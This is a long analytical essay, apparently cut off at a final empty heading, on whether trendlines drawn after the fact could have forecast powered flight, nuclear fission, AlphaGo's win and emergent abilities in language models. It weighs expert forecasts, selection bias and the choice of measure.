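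Gelman and Loken give the example of a study which found that women at peak fertility were three times as likely as other women to wear red or pink. The researchers defined peak fertility as days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle and called this standard practice. A similar study in the same journal that year compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25. A result for only red or only pink would also have fitted the theory. Gelman and Loken accepted that the researchers had set out to test one hypothesis, but argued that one hypothesis allows many analyses and that each choice feels like the only sensible one to a person looking at the data.

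Someone fitting a trendline is in the same position. If a line through the price of a component leads to the event, they have no reason to plot the component's weight, though weight might have seemed the obvious thing to plot if the price had not fit.

Suppose there are five plausible measures, four start dates and three curve shapes. That makes 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 possible lines. Suppose also that each has a 5% chance of landing near the event by luck. This would be true if a line could equally well have pointed to any of eighty years, and "near" meant a particular four-year window. If the lines are independent, the probability that at least one lands near the event is

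1 − 0.95^60 = 0.954, or about 95%.

The figure is the same for an analyst who draws only one line, as long as they would have ended up with whichever of the sixty lines worked.

Real lines are correlated, which lowers the probability of a lucky hit. Two lines for the same measure share most of their data, so if one misses, the other probably does too. In the extreme case where all twelve lines for each measure agree, there are only five independent chances, and the probability falls to 23%.

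The last column of the table shows how much a hit can count as evidence of a real trend. The calculation assumes, in the trendline's favor, that the analyst would certainly find a line near the event if a real trend led to it, so each value is 1 divided by the probability of a lucky hit.

| Independent chances | Probability of at least one lucky hit | Most that a hit can favour a real trend over luck |
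|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20 to 1 |
| 5 | 23% | 4.4 to 1 |
| 20 | 64% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 60 | 95% | 1.05 to 1 |

A line fixed in advance can therefore provide up to 4.3 bits of evidence, while the best of sixty independent lines provides less than a tenth of a bit. The same line could appear in the top row or the bottom row, depending on how many other lines the analyst would have accepted. A reader usually cannot tell that number from the chart.

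### The argument against late trendlines

The case for distrusting such lines can be put in four steps:

1. Almost any technology has many measures that someone could plot.
2. On some of them, the event falls near a smooth curve.
3. People pick the smooth curve once they know about the event.
4. Its fit is therefore weak evidence that anyone could have forecast the event.

There are usually many possible measures, but some are more natural than others, and an analyst who takes the obvious one has had fewer chances to find a trend by luck. METR's choice of software tasks might look selective, so in 2025 it estimated time horizons in other fields. Software was not an outlier, as horizons for science questions, mathematics contests and software were all between 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months.

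In those fields, however, a computer can check the answers. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), argues that this makes them a poor guide to real work. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google on tasks that staff gave to AI, which were messier and had much shorter horizons. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. METR's November update supports him on one point, since its staff judged none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them to be useful. METR's measure may be the natural choice for tasks with checkable answers and still be the wrong one for forecasting jobs or research. It helps if people were already using a measure before the event, because they cannot have chosen it to fit the event.

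An analyst is less likely to find a smooth curve that fits when the change is very large. Nuclear weapons were a jump of 7,000 years' worth of progress in energy per weight, and no reasonable start date or curve shape would make that jump look smooth, although a different measure might. Gelman and Loken similarly concede that flexible analysis does little harm when real differences are large and measurements are precise. METR's estimates rose about 90-fold between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, while a single estimate is often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. All three start dates give rapid growth. The evidence that the trend exists is therefore much stronger than the evidence for its exact rate, which a forecaster needs to name a date.

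People sometimes pick the curve before the event. METR published its trend in March 2025, and others have used it to make forecasts that anyone can check. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted what the longest time horizon would be at the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours. She raised her median to 24 hours because progress might have sped up, and gave 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles.

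Claude Opus 4.6 then came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. By 5 March Cotra considered her software forecasts much too conservative. She had correctly expected rapid growth, but had mainly been unsure which period's growth rate to use. The outcome will be hard to score exactly because the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

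Even a line drawn before the event is a forecast only of the quantity on its axis, such as the power-to-weight ratio of engines. When OpenAI published its perplexity figures, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of perplexity.

A line found after the event can still identify a real cause, even though nobody could have used it as a forecast. Gelman and Loken imagine researchers who admit that different data would have led to a different paper, but reply that they found what they found. They sympathise with this reply but point out that the usual significance test then loses its meaning. The result has to be weighed together with how plausible it was beforehand.

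In an experiment on precognition, students guessed the future position of erotic pictures correctly 53.1% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. If every success rate had been equally plausible beforehand, that result would make a real effect more than 99% likely. But that assumption is unreasonable, because nobody had reliably produced such an effect before. Likewise, a trendline deserves more trust when there is an independent reason, such as known physics, for its measure to matter.

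A line drawn after the event deserves more trust if it passes a test on data the analyst did not use to choose it. The analyst can run a hindcast, applying the same rule to other periods, or look for other consequences of the supposed cause. For example, if light engines determined when people first flew, other machines that needed light engines should have become practical at about the same time.

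## The Wright Flyer and nuclear fission: forecasts before, trendlines after

Writers on forecasting often cite powered flight and nuclear fission, usually as proof that experts fail to predict breakthroughs. In both cases, some people published forecasts beforehand, and others have since drawn trendlines that lead up to the event.

### What people wrote before December 1903

Octave Chanute, a French-born American railway engineer, knew the earlier attempts at flight better than almost anyone. His book *Progress in Flying Machines* (1894) surveyed them and concluded that people could reasonably hope to fly eventually. He gave no year, but he broke the problem into ten parts, including the motor, wings, balance, steering and landing. He thought balance was the most important part still unsolved, which was a good forecast of where the difficulty lay.

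Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had more money than the Wrights. In 1896 his unmanned steam-powered models flew more than half a mile over the Potomac River, and in 1898 the US War Department gave him $50,000 to build a machine that could carry a person. His assistant tried to fly it on 7 October and 8 December 1903, and it fell into the river both times. The grant shows that some officials thought flight likely enough to pay for. After the crashes, newspaper forecasts in late 1903 were likely to be unusually pessimistic.

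Two days after the first crash, the *New York Times* published an editorial called "Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly". It suggested that mathematicians and mechanics might produce a working machine in one to ten million years, a figure based on a comparison with the evolution of birds. The Wrights flew sixty-nine days later. The editorial was sarcastic, so scoring it as a serious estimate would be unfair.

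*The Washington Post* declared on Christmas Eve 1897 that "man can't fly", according to *A Legacy of Greatness*, a history page from the FAA, the American aviation regulator. The page describes scientists and the public as nearly certain that human flight was impossible. That may be true of the public, but Chanute and Langley, both respected figures, were working on the problem.

The most eminent doubter was the astronomer Simon Newcomb. In *McClure's Magazine* in September 1901, he pointed out that doubling every dimension of a flying machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four. A machine big enough for a person would therefore have to lift more weight per square foot of wing than a small model, and he thought it would take a new metal or a new force to carry someone about at will. The geometry is right, but an aeroplane does not have to be an enlarged model, and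 a lighter engine leaves more weight for the pilot. In *The Independent* on 22 October 1903, Newcomb asked how a pilot kept up by his speed could ever stop. A blunter sentence, in which he calls flight "utterly impossible", is usually quoted without a source.

People also often say that Wilbur Wright predicted in 1901 that flight was fifty years away. The earliest source is a speech he gave to the Aéro-Club de France in 1908, in which he recalled telling his brother this. Orville later remembered the figure as a thousand years. Michael Aird's *Failures in technology forecasting* (2020), an essay about several such stories, suggests three explanations other than a sincere forecast. Wilbur may have invented the story to make the achievement seem more remarkable, he may have misremembered what he said, or he may have been venting frustration.

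Frustration seems the most likely of the three, because the brothers' 1901 glider had just produced much less lift than they had calculated. Ordinary hindsight bias would instead have led him to remember expecting success. In a surviving letter to the Smithsonian, written on 30 May 1899, Wilbur said he was convinced that human flight was possible, but he gave no date for it there either.

The people closest to the problem mostly expected flight to come, but none of them recorded a probability or a year that anyone could score. A trendline would have helped them if it could have given the year.

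### Engine power against bird muscle

Daniel Kokotajlo's essay *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* imagines an argument between two people in the late 1800s. One thinks that engine power and weight matter most. He says that once engines deliver more power for their weight than bird muscle does, someone should be able to build a flying machine within a few years. The other replies that nobody understands how birds soar or keep from crashing, and that evolution needed billions of generations to produce them, so engineers may need a very long search too. The second character is realistic, since the *Times* editorial made much the same argument.

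Kokotajlo thinks his chart shows that the first man was right. When he began writing, he had only a hunch that power-to-weight was the key variable. Halfway through the first draft, he looked up the Wright Flyer's motor and found that its power-to-weight ratio was close to that of bird muscle. During the second draft, his research assistant Amogh Nanjajjar collected figures for other engines, which showed the ratio improving over time and reaching that of bird muscle at about the time of the flight.

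This is better than trying sixty lines and keeping the best one, because Kokotajlo committed himself to a measure and a threshold before he saw the numbers, and so risked being wrong. The Flyer's motor might have been ten times weaker than bird muscle, or engines might have passed bird muscle in 1850. Either result would have counted against his argument.

It falls well short of a forecast, though. Kokotajlo knew that flight had come in 1903, from a petrol engine on fixed wings, and that knowledge probably shaped his hunch about which variable mattered. Somebody in 1890 would have had to choose power-to-weight over wing shape, strength of materials or the skill of the pilot without knowing this. If the hunch had failed, he might have dropped the example, and readers would never have heard of it.

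Flight is also a favourable example. People hoping for fusion power can make a similar argument, since the sun shows that fusion works and the main variables are temperature and pressure. Researchers have improved both for decades without producing a commercial power station. Kokotajlo himself calls flight weak evidence and would like a wider study of attempts to build something that nature already had.

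Nanjajjar could not find the power or weight of many engines. Many of the steam figures use the weight of a whole locomotive, and Kokotajlo guesses that about half of that weight was not engine, so those points should be about twice as high. The figure for birds comes from one species, but Kokotajlo argues that the chart would look basically the same if bird muscle were twice or half as powerful.

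The chart might, but a date read off it would not. If the ratio doubled every ten years, for example, doubling the threshold would make the date ten years later, and halving it would make the date ten years earlier. Kokotajlo claims only that the engines determined the decade, and at that rate a twofold error would be enough to miss by a decade.

Someone in 1900 might also have picked a different threshold. Kokotajlo estimates that human muscle at its best delivers about a tenth of the power of bird muscle for the same weight. An engineer who used human muscle as the standard, perhaps because people had spent centuries trying to fly by flapping wings, would have expected powered flight 33 years earlier at the same rate of doubling.

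### What the lines would have said in 1900

An engineer using Kokotajlo's rule in 1900 would probably have said that flight was already possible. Hiram Maxim, an American-born inventor working in England, built a huge steam-powered machine that lifted off its test track in 1894 with a crew aboard. He could not control it well and soon gave up. "Any year now" would have been an excellent answer in 1900, much better than fifty years or a million. But the rule would have given the same answer in 1894, nine years too early.

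The engines of 1903 fit the rule even less well. Langley's delivered about 52 horsepower and weighed a little over 200 pounds with its cooling water. The Wrights' delivered 12 horsepower and weighed about 180 pounds, and according to American Heritage's *Airplane* (2025) it was barely powerful enough to keep the machine in the air. A line through engine data cannot explain why Langley's machine ended up in the river when its engine produced nearly four times as much power per pound as the Wrights'.

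The Wrights instead had control and a better understanding of wings. The essay *Brains planes blimps and algorithms* describes how they studied birds, worked with simple models of lift, tested and refined those models in a wind tunnel, designed new gliders from the results, and only then built the powered machine. The tunnel tests in the winter of 1901 mattered because the published figures for lift had misled them.

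Kokotajlo argues in response that insight and experiment decided who invented the aeroplane but not in which decade. Better engines make the design problem easier, and with engines a hundred times more powerful for their weight, very crude designs would fly. He suspects that a critic in 1895 could have argued plausibly, but wrongly, that controlling a machine in flight would take far longer.

Events in Europe partly support him. Alberto Santos-Dumont flew 220 metres near Paris in November 1906 in a clumsy machine with an engine of about 50 horsepower. He was three years behind the Wrights, so a world without them might still have had aeroplanes before 1910. The test is imperfect because Chanute had lectured in Paris in 1903 about the Wrights' gliders, and French experimenters were copying them. The War Department also could not have used a rule that is right to within a decade to predict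 that Langley would fail.

Glide distances, by contrast, showed no progress in the ten years before the aeroplane. In Germany, Otto Lilienthal was gliding as far as 250 metres by 1893. The best glide by Chanute's team in 1896 was 109 metres, and the Wrights' best in 1902 was 190. An analyst who plotted these distances might have concluded that the field was stuck.

Distance was a poor measure because it depends on the hill and the wind. The important improvement was in control. Lilienthal balanced by swinging his body, and he died after a crash in 1896. By 1902 the Wrights could twist the wings and turn a rudder. A chart of how well pilots could steer might have climbed steeply towards 1903, but nobody was measuring it. Even with measurements, an engineer would have had to guess how good a glider must be before adding an engine makes sense.

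### When the aeroplane began to matter

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed in their 2021 debate about whether the flight of 17 December 1903, the event considered so far, is the right one to predict. Christiano held that people had to improve the Flyer a lot before it mattered, that aviation became more like an industry as they did so, and that this explains why so few people were working on aviation in 1903. The brothers' prototypes before the Flyer didn't fly under power at all, and Yudkowsky had remarked a week earlier that they were not machines that flew 80% slower.

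The Flyer's record fits Christiano's view. Its first flight covered 120 feet in 12 seconds, and its fourth and last that day covered 852 feet in just under a minute. The machine was then damaged and never flew again. National Geographic's *The Wright Brothers built this plane—and changed the world forever* recounts that the brothers were back near Kitty Hawk more than four years later with a new model they hoped would make money. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* puts the average growth in the speed record at 16 mph a year until 1956. Anyone trying to predict when aeroplanes would change travel or war had years of visible progress to work from.

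Yudkowsky is right that no slower aeroplane came before the Flyer, although it had partial predecessors. Langley's models of 1896 flew under power without a pilot, and the Wrights' glider of 1902 carried a pilot but had no engine. Nobody had managed a sustained, controlled flight with both an engine and a pilot. That changed in one morning, and there had been no half-successful version a year earlier as a warning.

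The Wrights' later flights fit neither view neatly. In October 1905, Wilbur flew about 24 miles in a single flight, roughly 150 times as far as the best flight of 1903. The aeroplane did have to improve a great deal, as Christiano says, but most of the improvement in distance took less than two years, and very few people were watching.

Yudkowsky and Christiano mostly accept the same facts but want forecasts of different things. Failing to predict the first flight in 1903 did an investor or a general almost no harm, because they still had time to react. The failure would matter much more for a technology whose first working version is already powerful. Yudkowsky brought up the atomic bomb and said somebody could surely draw a graph on which even nuclear weapons look like business as usual, especially if it plotted destruction against the whole industry's spending. Christiano answered that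 the bomb was closer to this kind of technology than almost any other invention, but that it still took years and, by his estimate, tens of billions of dollars. He thought it would have needed a few more years and tens of billions more to significantly improve destruction per dollar.

### Rutherford, Szilard and Fermi

Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in September 1933 that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for power was talking moonshine. The earliest source is a report in *The Times* of London the next day. Rutherford was right about the experiments he was discussing, which fired particles at atoms and used far more energy than they released. But he gave no date or probability for the forecast, and a reactor was running nine years later.

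Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read the report and was annoyed. Soon afterwards he thought of a way around the difficulty. A neutron has no electric charge, so it can enter a nucleus easily. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could produce four, and the reaction would keep itself going. He did not know of any such element. Chemists in Berlin did not find the crucial evidence that uranium nuclei split until December 1938.

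In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord places Szilard's idea on the morning after Rutherford's speech. He notes in a footnote that the exact timing and how much Szilard had worked out are disputed, and that Rutherford may have been hiding a danger he had seen. Aird adds that Rutherford's dismissal helped cause the discovery, so the timing was less of a coincidence than it sounds. One commenter on *Failures in technology forecasting* thought this made technology look even less predictable, because Rutherford could hardly have expected his remark to provoke the discovery.

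Enrico Fermi, who later led the team that built the first reactor, told Szilard in 1939 that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility". When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi objected that ten per cent is not remote if it means people may die of it. The conversation is known mainly from Szilard's later recollections, so the figure is less reliable than a written forecast would be.

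If Fermi did say ten per cent, his forecast was poor but not disgraceful. Its Brier score is 0.81 and its log score is −3.3, which is 2.3 bits worse than a forecast of 50 per cent. He may still have been well calibrated, but nobody has collected his other forecasts to check. The words "remote possibility" did more harm than the number, because most listeners would take them to mean something much less likely than ten per cent.

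One commenter on the essay objected to this defence, arguing that a correct forecast that leaves the wrong impression is hardly more useful than a wrong one. The commenter added that, about four years before the first reactor ran, Fermi still thought a chain reaction was probably impossible. This is a fair point about how little anyone knew in early 1939, and it counts against the idea that such breakthroughs are easy to foresee, but it doesn't show that Fermi was overconfident.

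The physics also explains why outsiders would have had little warning. Whether a chain reaction sustains itself depends on the multiplication factor *k*, the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the previous one. After *n* generations, a starting population of neutrons has changed by a factor of

*k*ⁿ

With *k* = 0.999, ten thousand generations reduce the neutron population to about 0.005% of its original size. With *k* = 1.001, they multiply it by about 22,000. An observer who measured only the energy output would see almost none and then a great deal, though *k* had barely changed. Yudkowsky used this example in the debate, saying that there certainly was an almost critical pile of uranium, one hour before the critical one.

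Fermi's team, however, could measure *k* directly. Their first large test, at Columbia University in 1941, gave 0.87, and they knew that purer materials and a better arrangement would raise it. On 2 December 1942, in Chicago, they brought it just above 1. Unlike Kokotajlo's imaginary engineer, they had chosen their measure in advance and knew the threshold from theory. An engineer in 1900 could only guess that bird muscle set the right threshold.

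In July 1941, the British government's MAUD committee judged that a uranium bomb was feasible and that the material for the first one could be ready by the end of 1943. The first test took place in July 1945, so the committee was too optimistic by about a year and a half. It had based its estimate on the physics of uranium, and a trendline of the power of explosives up to 1938 would not have helped.

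It is harder to say who else was surprised. Yudkowsky believes that people outside the project probably still thought nuclear energy was fifty years away while the reactor was running. Aird notes that somewhat more people knew than this suggests, because Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union had their own programmes and Soviet leaders knew about the American one. But Harry Truman learned of the bomb only when he became president, and most of the people working on it did not know what it was for. Aird found no clear evidence of what uninformed scientists would have said if asked.

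### Stories picked for being wrong

Ord and Yudkowsky both used Rutherford, Fermi and Wilbur Wright to argue that confident dismissals by experts deserve little trust. Aird agrees with much of their conclusion but thinks these stories support it less than they appear to. He also searched for the first and last quotations on a popular list of eminent people calling flight impossible. The first seemed genuine, but he found the last only on other pages that repeated it without a source.

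Even if every story were accurate, the selection could still be biased, because someone who wants to show that experts fail will look for failures or remember the ones others have already used. Aird argues that we would expect to hear about a few such cases whether experts were usually right or usually wrong.

Some arithmetic shows how strong this objection is. Suppose that history contains a thousand confident dismissals of new technologies and that each had a 1% chance of being mistaken. About ten would be mistaken on average, and the chance of at least four mistakes would be 99%. If each had a 99% chance of being mistaken, the chance of at least four would be practically 100%. Four failures that a writer searched for therefore hardly distinguish excellent experts from hopeless ones. Four dismissals drawn at random could distinguish them, because the chance that all four were mistaken would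 be 96% with the hopeless experts and one in a hundred million with the excellent ones.

Someone arguing that long-range forecasting works could also select a favorable example. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, in which a scientist learns to release atomic energy in 1933, the year Szilard had his idea. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher whom Aird quotes, complains that in most arguments about long-range forecasting, one side cites prescient forecasts and the other cites embarrassing ones.

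Picked cases can still provide some evidence when there are few to pick from. If flight and nuclear weapons are both among the hundred most important inventions, and both surprised nearly everyone, then at least 2% of those inventions were surprises, however the two were chosen. This refutes the claim that such surprises never happen, but it doesn't show whether the true figure is 2% or 60%. Estimating it would require counting the surprises in a set of technologies that someone chose without knowing how they turned out.

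Aird also noticed that Ord, Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Stuart Russell drew on the same few stories. The most likely reason is that they had read one another or shared a source. He suggests that the overlap may also be weak evidence that clear cases of badly mistaken expert forecasts are hard to find, though he says he did not look for more.

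## Artificial intelligence: how the choice of measure creates or removes a jump

Computer Go is better documented than flight or fission, because programmers rated their programs for decades and several people publicly predicted when a program would beat the best humans. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. The size of this jump depends partly on how one measures a program's strength.

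### Forecasts before AlphaGo

In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat humans at Go, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Google's New AI Can Beat Human Champions at the Game of Go*. In 2007 Feng-Hsiung Hsu, chief engineer of the chess computer Deep Blue, expected it to take about ten years. In May 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading Go program Crazy Stone, also said "maybe ten years", and added that he did not like to make predictions. The last two forecasts appear in *The Mystery of Go* (2014), a blog post that excerpts a *Wired* article.

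Hsu predicted the date correctly, since AlphaGo won about nine years later, but he was wrong about the method. He expected little from Monte Carlo techniques, which judge a move by playing out many random games from it, and AlphaGo combined those techniques with neural networks.

Coulom gave no probabilities, so nobody can score his forecast exactly. If he meant that a win within ten years was 50% likely, with the same chance each year, then he gave about 12% to a win within 22 months, which is how long it took. His log score would be −3.1. That is a poor score on one question, but it does not indicate gross overconfidence.

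Other forecasters came closer. Michael Bowling, who had built a program that essentially solved a form of poker, said in early 2015 that it would take five years at most. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in the strength of Go programs and got 2015, one year too early. Both examples come from Brundage's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016), written just before the match with Lee Sedol. At about the same time, CNRS News' *Human vs Machine* reported that the AI world had not expected such progress for about another ten years. Brundage knew of no systematic survey behind claims like this, and thought they rested on a few selected remarks.

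Some experts avoided giving a date. In *Go-bot, go*, Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) wrote that progress had slowed in the past few years but that programs would "eventually" match the best humans. One reader who commented on *The Mystery of Go* guessed ten years but warned that the date was hard to predict because Go research had so little money. Another asked whether anyone had tried deep neural networks with reinforcement learning, which is roughly what DeepMind did, but then said the approach would not produce a top program.

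### A stone a year

A weaker Go player can start with extra stones on the board, and the number of stones needed for an even game measures the gap between the players. Among amateurs, one grade (called a dan at the higher levels) is worth about one stone. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that Go programs had gained about one stone a year for three decades. Faster hardware accounted for about half the gain.

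Progress was uneven. In one series of challenge matches against strong teenagers, the handicap programs needed fell from 17 stones to 13 in a single year, and at another time it did not change for three years. The early data are also poor because programs seldom played in human tournaments. Ratings from online play are better. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) lists the program Zen at 1 dan in 2009 and 5 dan in 2012.

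To turn this trend into a date, a forecaster also needs to know how strong the best humans are. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* treats the highest professional grade as equal to 9 dan on the amateur scale. A program at 5 dan in 2012 that gained a stone a year would have reached 9 dan in 2016, the year AlphaGo won. Starting the calculation in 2014, when programs still needed a four-stone handicap against professionals, gives 2018.

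Both dates are closer than Coulom's 2024, but only Yamashita made his extrapolation before the event.

### How far ahead of trend?

In an online discussion of AlphaGo with Cotra and Yudkowsky in September 2021, Christiano revised his estimate of the jump as they talked. He first measured it in handicap stones. The best programs of 2012 were at 4 or 5 dan, and the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 was 4 or 5 stones stronger, about in line with the old trend. By late 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely by playing against itself, was about 8 stones stronger than that version. Christiano put it 7 to 10 stones ahead of the trend, subtracted about 3 for extra computing power, and judged the result to be 5 or 6 years ahead of schedule.

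Yudkowsky distrusted the unit because he thought the Elo rating was the obvious measure. He worried that someone had looked back for a "hindsightful metric" that made events look predictable again.

Elo ratings turn the difference between two players, *d*, into an expected share of wins:

expected share for the stronger player = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A lead of 200 points therefore means winning about three games in four. Christiano explained that by a stone he simply meant a fixed number of Elo points, about 230. He then redid the calculation in Elo. Programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, and AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012, which is 16 years of progress in 5 years:

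3,200 ÷ 200 − 5 = 11 years ahead

Some of this came from using more hardware during play, and ratings based on self-play tend to exaggerate differences, so he lowered the figure to 7–9 years. In a later edit he gave 10 years as his best guess and agreed that this was much more than 5.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) gives ratings for each version of AlphaGo, and a chart in *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) puts Crazy Stone at about 1,900. The fourth column below applies Christiano's rate to these ratings and uses Crazy Stone's rating as the 2012 level.

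| Program | Date | Elo rating | Years ahead of trend | Hardware used in play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (beat Fan Hui) | October 2015 | 3,144 | about 3 | 176 graphics chips |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol) | March 2016 | 3,739 | about 5 | 48 of Google's AI chips |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | about 10 | 4 of Google's AI chips |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | about 11 | 4 of Google's AI chips |

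More than half of the lead came after the match with Lee Sedol. A forecaster who relied on the old trend could have been nearly right about when a program would beat the best humans but still badly underestimated how strong programs would be eighteen months later.

The later figures are also less certain. A gap of 3,200 points implies that the weaker program would win about one game in a hundred million. Nobody can check that directly, so the rating depends on a chain of comparisons between programs closer in strength.

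### Did hindsight choose the measure?

Christiano also replied that his graph of Go progress dated from 2014 and so could not have been made with hindsight. Grace's report is even older, dated December 2013. These dates show that nobody chose the rate of one stone a year to make AlphaGo look ordinary. They do not rule out hindsight in the choices Christiano made in 2021, such as starting from 2012 and subtracting something for hardware. He also chose to judge the jump by AlphaGo Zero, which made the jump larger and weakened his own case.

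The unit made less difference here than Yudkowsky suspected, though his warning is sound in general. At 230 points to the stone, 3,200 points is about 14 stones, or 9 years ahead of a trend of one stone a year. Subtracting the 3 stones Christiano allowed for computing power gives 6 years, which was his first answer. The difference between 6 and 11 years therefore comes from the allowance for hardware and from rounding the old rate from 230 points to 200.

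Real handicap games would have made more difference. In the forum thread *AlphaZero paper published in journal Science*, the user seberle remembered reading before AlphaGo that some professionals thought the best humans would need no more than four stones against perfect play. If they were right, and the best humans are at 9 dan, no program can be stronger than 13 dan. Even a perfect program that started at 5 dan in 2012 could have gained at most 8 stones by 2017, which is only 3 years ahead of trend. The thread also quotes another user who compared converting Elo into handicaps to converting apples into volts.

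Charting a longer period also makes the jump less noticeable. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* dates the first Go program to 1968 and AlphaGo's win over Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, to May 2017. On a chart of those 49 years, AlphaGo's lead is a steep section at the end of a long rise.

Grace pointed out before AlphaGo that progress slowing on one measure is always speeding up on some other. For example, as computers repeatedly double in speed, a chess program's rating rises by a similar amount each time, while the number of positions it examines grows exponentially.

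### What money and computing power explain

Before AlphaGo, individuals, pairs or small university groups wrote most Go programs. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on the project. AlphaGo used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips against Fan Hui, according to computer-go.info, whereas programs at a tournament in November 2014 ran on laptops with two processor cores.

Google's *AlphaGo* (2016) reported that AlphaGo won 499 of 500 games against other leading programs while running on a single machine. Brundage points out that the hardware was unequal, since the single-machine version in DeepMind's published ratings used eight graphics chips and the rival program Crazy Stone used none. With one graphics chip, AlphaGo would have rated only slightly above Crazy Stone. More hardware alone raised its rating from about 2,200 Elo to well over 3,000, or from amateur to professional strength.

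Only part of this hardware should be subtracted from the jump. Faster hardware had produced around half of the old trend, so only the increase beyond the usual growth can explain why AlphaGo was ahead of that trend.

Hardware explains much less of the later progress. AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to none, using one-twelfth as many of Google's chips. Silver and colleagues found that two changes to the neural network's design each added about 600 Elo points, equal to three years of progress at the old rate. But the chip counts exclude the hardware used for training, in which the strongest version of AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games against itself over 40 days.

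Alex Champandard, who followed AI in games, recalled that experts at a meeting about a year earlier had generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or others could speed up progress. Other teams' programs were also improving. Facebook's gained two or three grades in a few months, and a new version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016, reportedly after its programmers added neural networks.

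Yudkowsky and Christiano draw different lessons from this. In the earlier part of their debate, they considered whether small technical advances can have abrupt results, and Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo added little to existing AI technology yet still broke the trend in Go. Christiano thinks such jumps happen mainly where few people have been trying, as in Go, and become rarer as a field attracts more money. On either view, forecasting the next program's strength from that of past programs also required an assumption about how much effort somebody would put into it.

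### Emergent abilities

A similar dispute arose over language models, this time about jumps in ability as models grow larger rather than over time. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They collected many examples in which models scored near chance until they reached a certain size and then improved sharply. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models.

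Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) disagreed in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, both of which gave no credit for nearly right answers. When they scored arithmetic answers by their distance from the correct string of digits, the models improved smoothly with size. They also made image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

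Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a problem right, and its errors are independent. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, it solves the problem with probability *p*¹⁰. The models in the table below get larger with each row.

| Accuracy on each step | Success on the whole problem |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

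Accuracy on each step rises by about ten percentage points per row, while success on the whole problem barely changes at first and then rises sharply. A small test makes the change look even more sudden, because with only 100 problems, the model in the second row has a 55% chance of solving none.

Suppose a forecaster has seen only the first four models. Extending the left-hand column gives 90% for the next model, and 0.9¹⁰ is 35%, the correct answer. Someone who had only the right-hand column and assumed the latest gain would repeat would have forecast about 19%.

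The jump still matters to anyone who needs the whole problem solved. In the 2021 exchange with Christiano and colleagues, Yudkowsky called a self-driving car that copes with 99% of road situations almost worthless economically. Per-step accuracy can help a forecaster predict when such a system will become useful, but it does not make the change in usefulness gradual.

Before it finished training GPT-4, OpenAI used a smoother score to predict how well the model would do on a group of programming problems, based on results from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the prediction was accurate. But OpenAI had left out the fifteen hardest problems, and GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. Outsiders also have only the company's word that it made the prediction in advance.

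Later research found jumps that remain when the score is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by how well they predict text. On some tasks, models stayed at chance until their prediction error fell below a certain level, even when the score gave partial credit. A forecaster who had only models with error above that level would have had no trend to extend.

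Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found a partial way around this problem in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear earlier. This sometimes let them predict whether the ability would appear in ordinary models trained with up to four times as much computing power. That is useful warning, but AI companies often increase computing power by more than that between generations.

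### Two measures of progress in 2026

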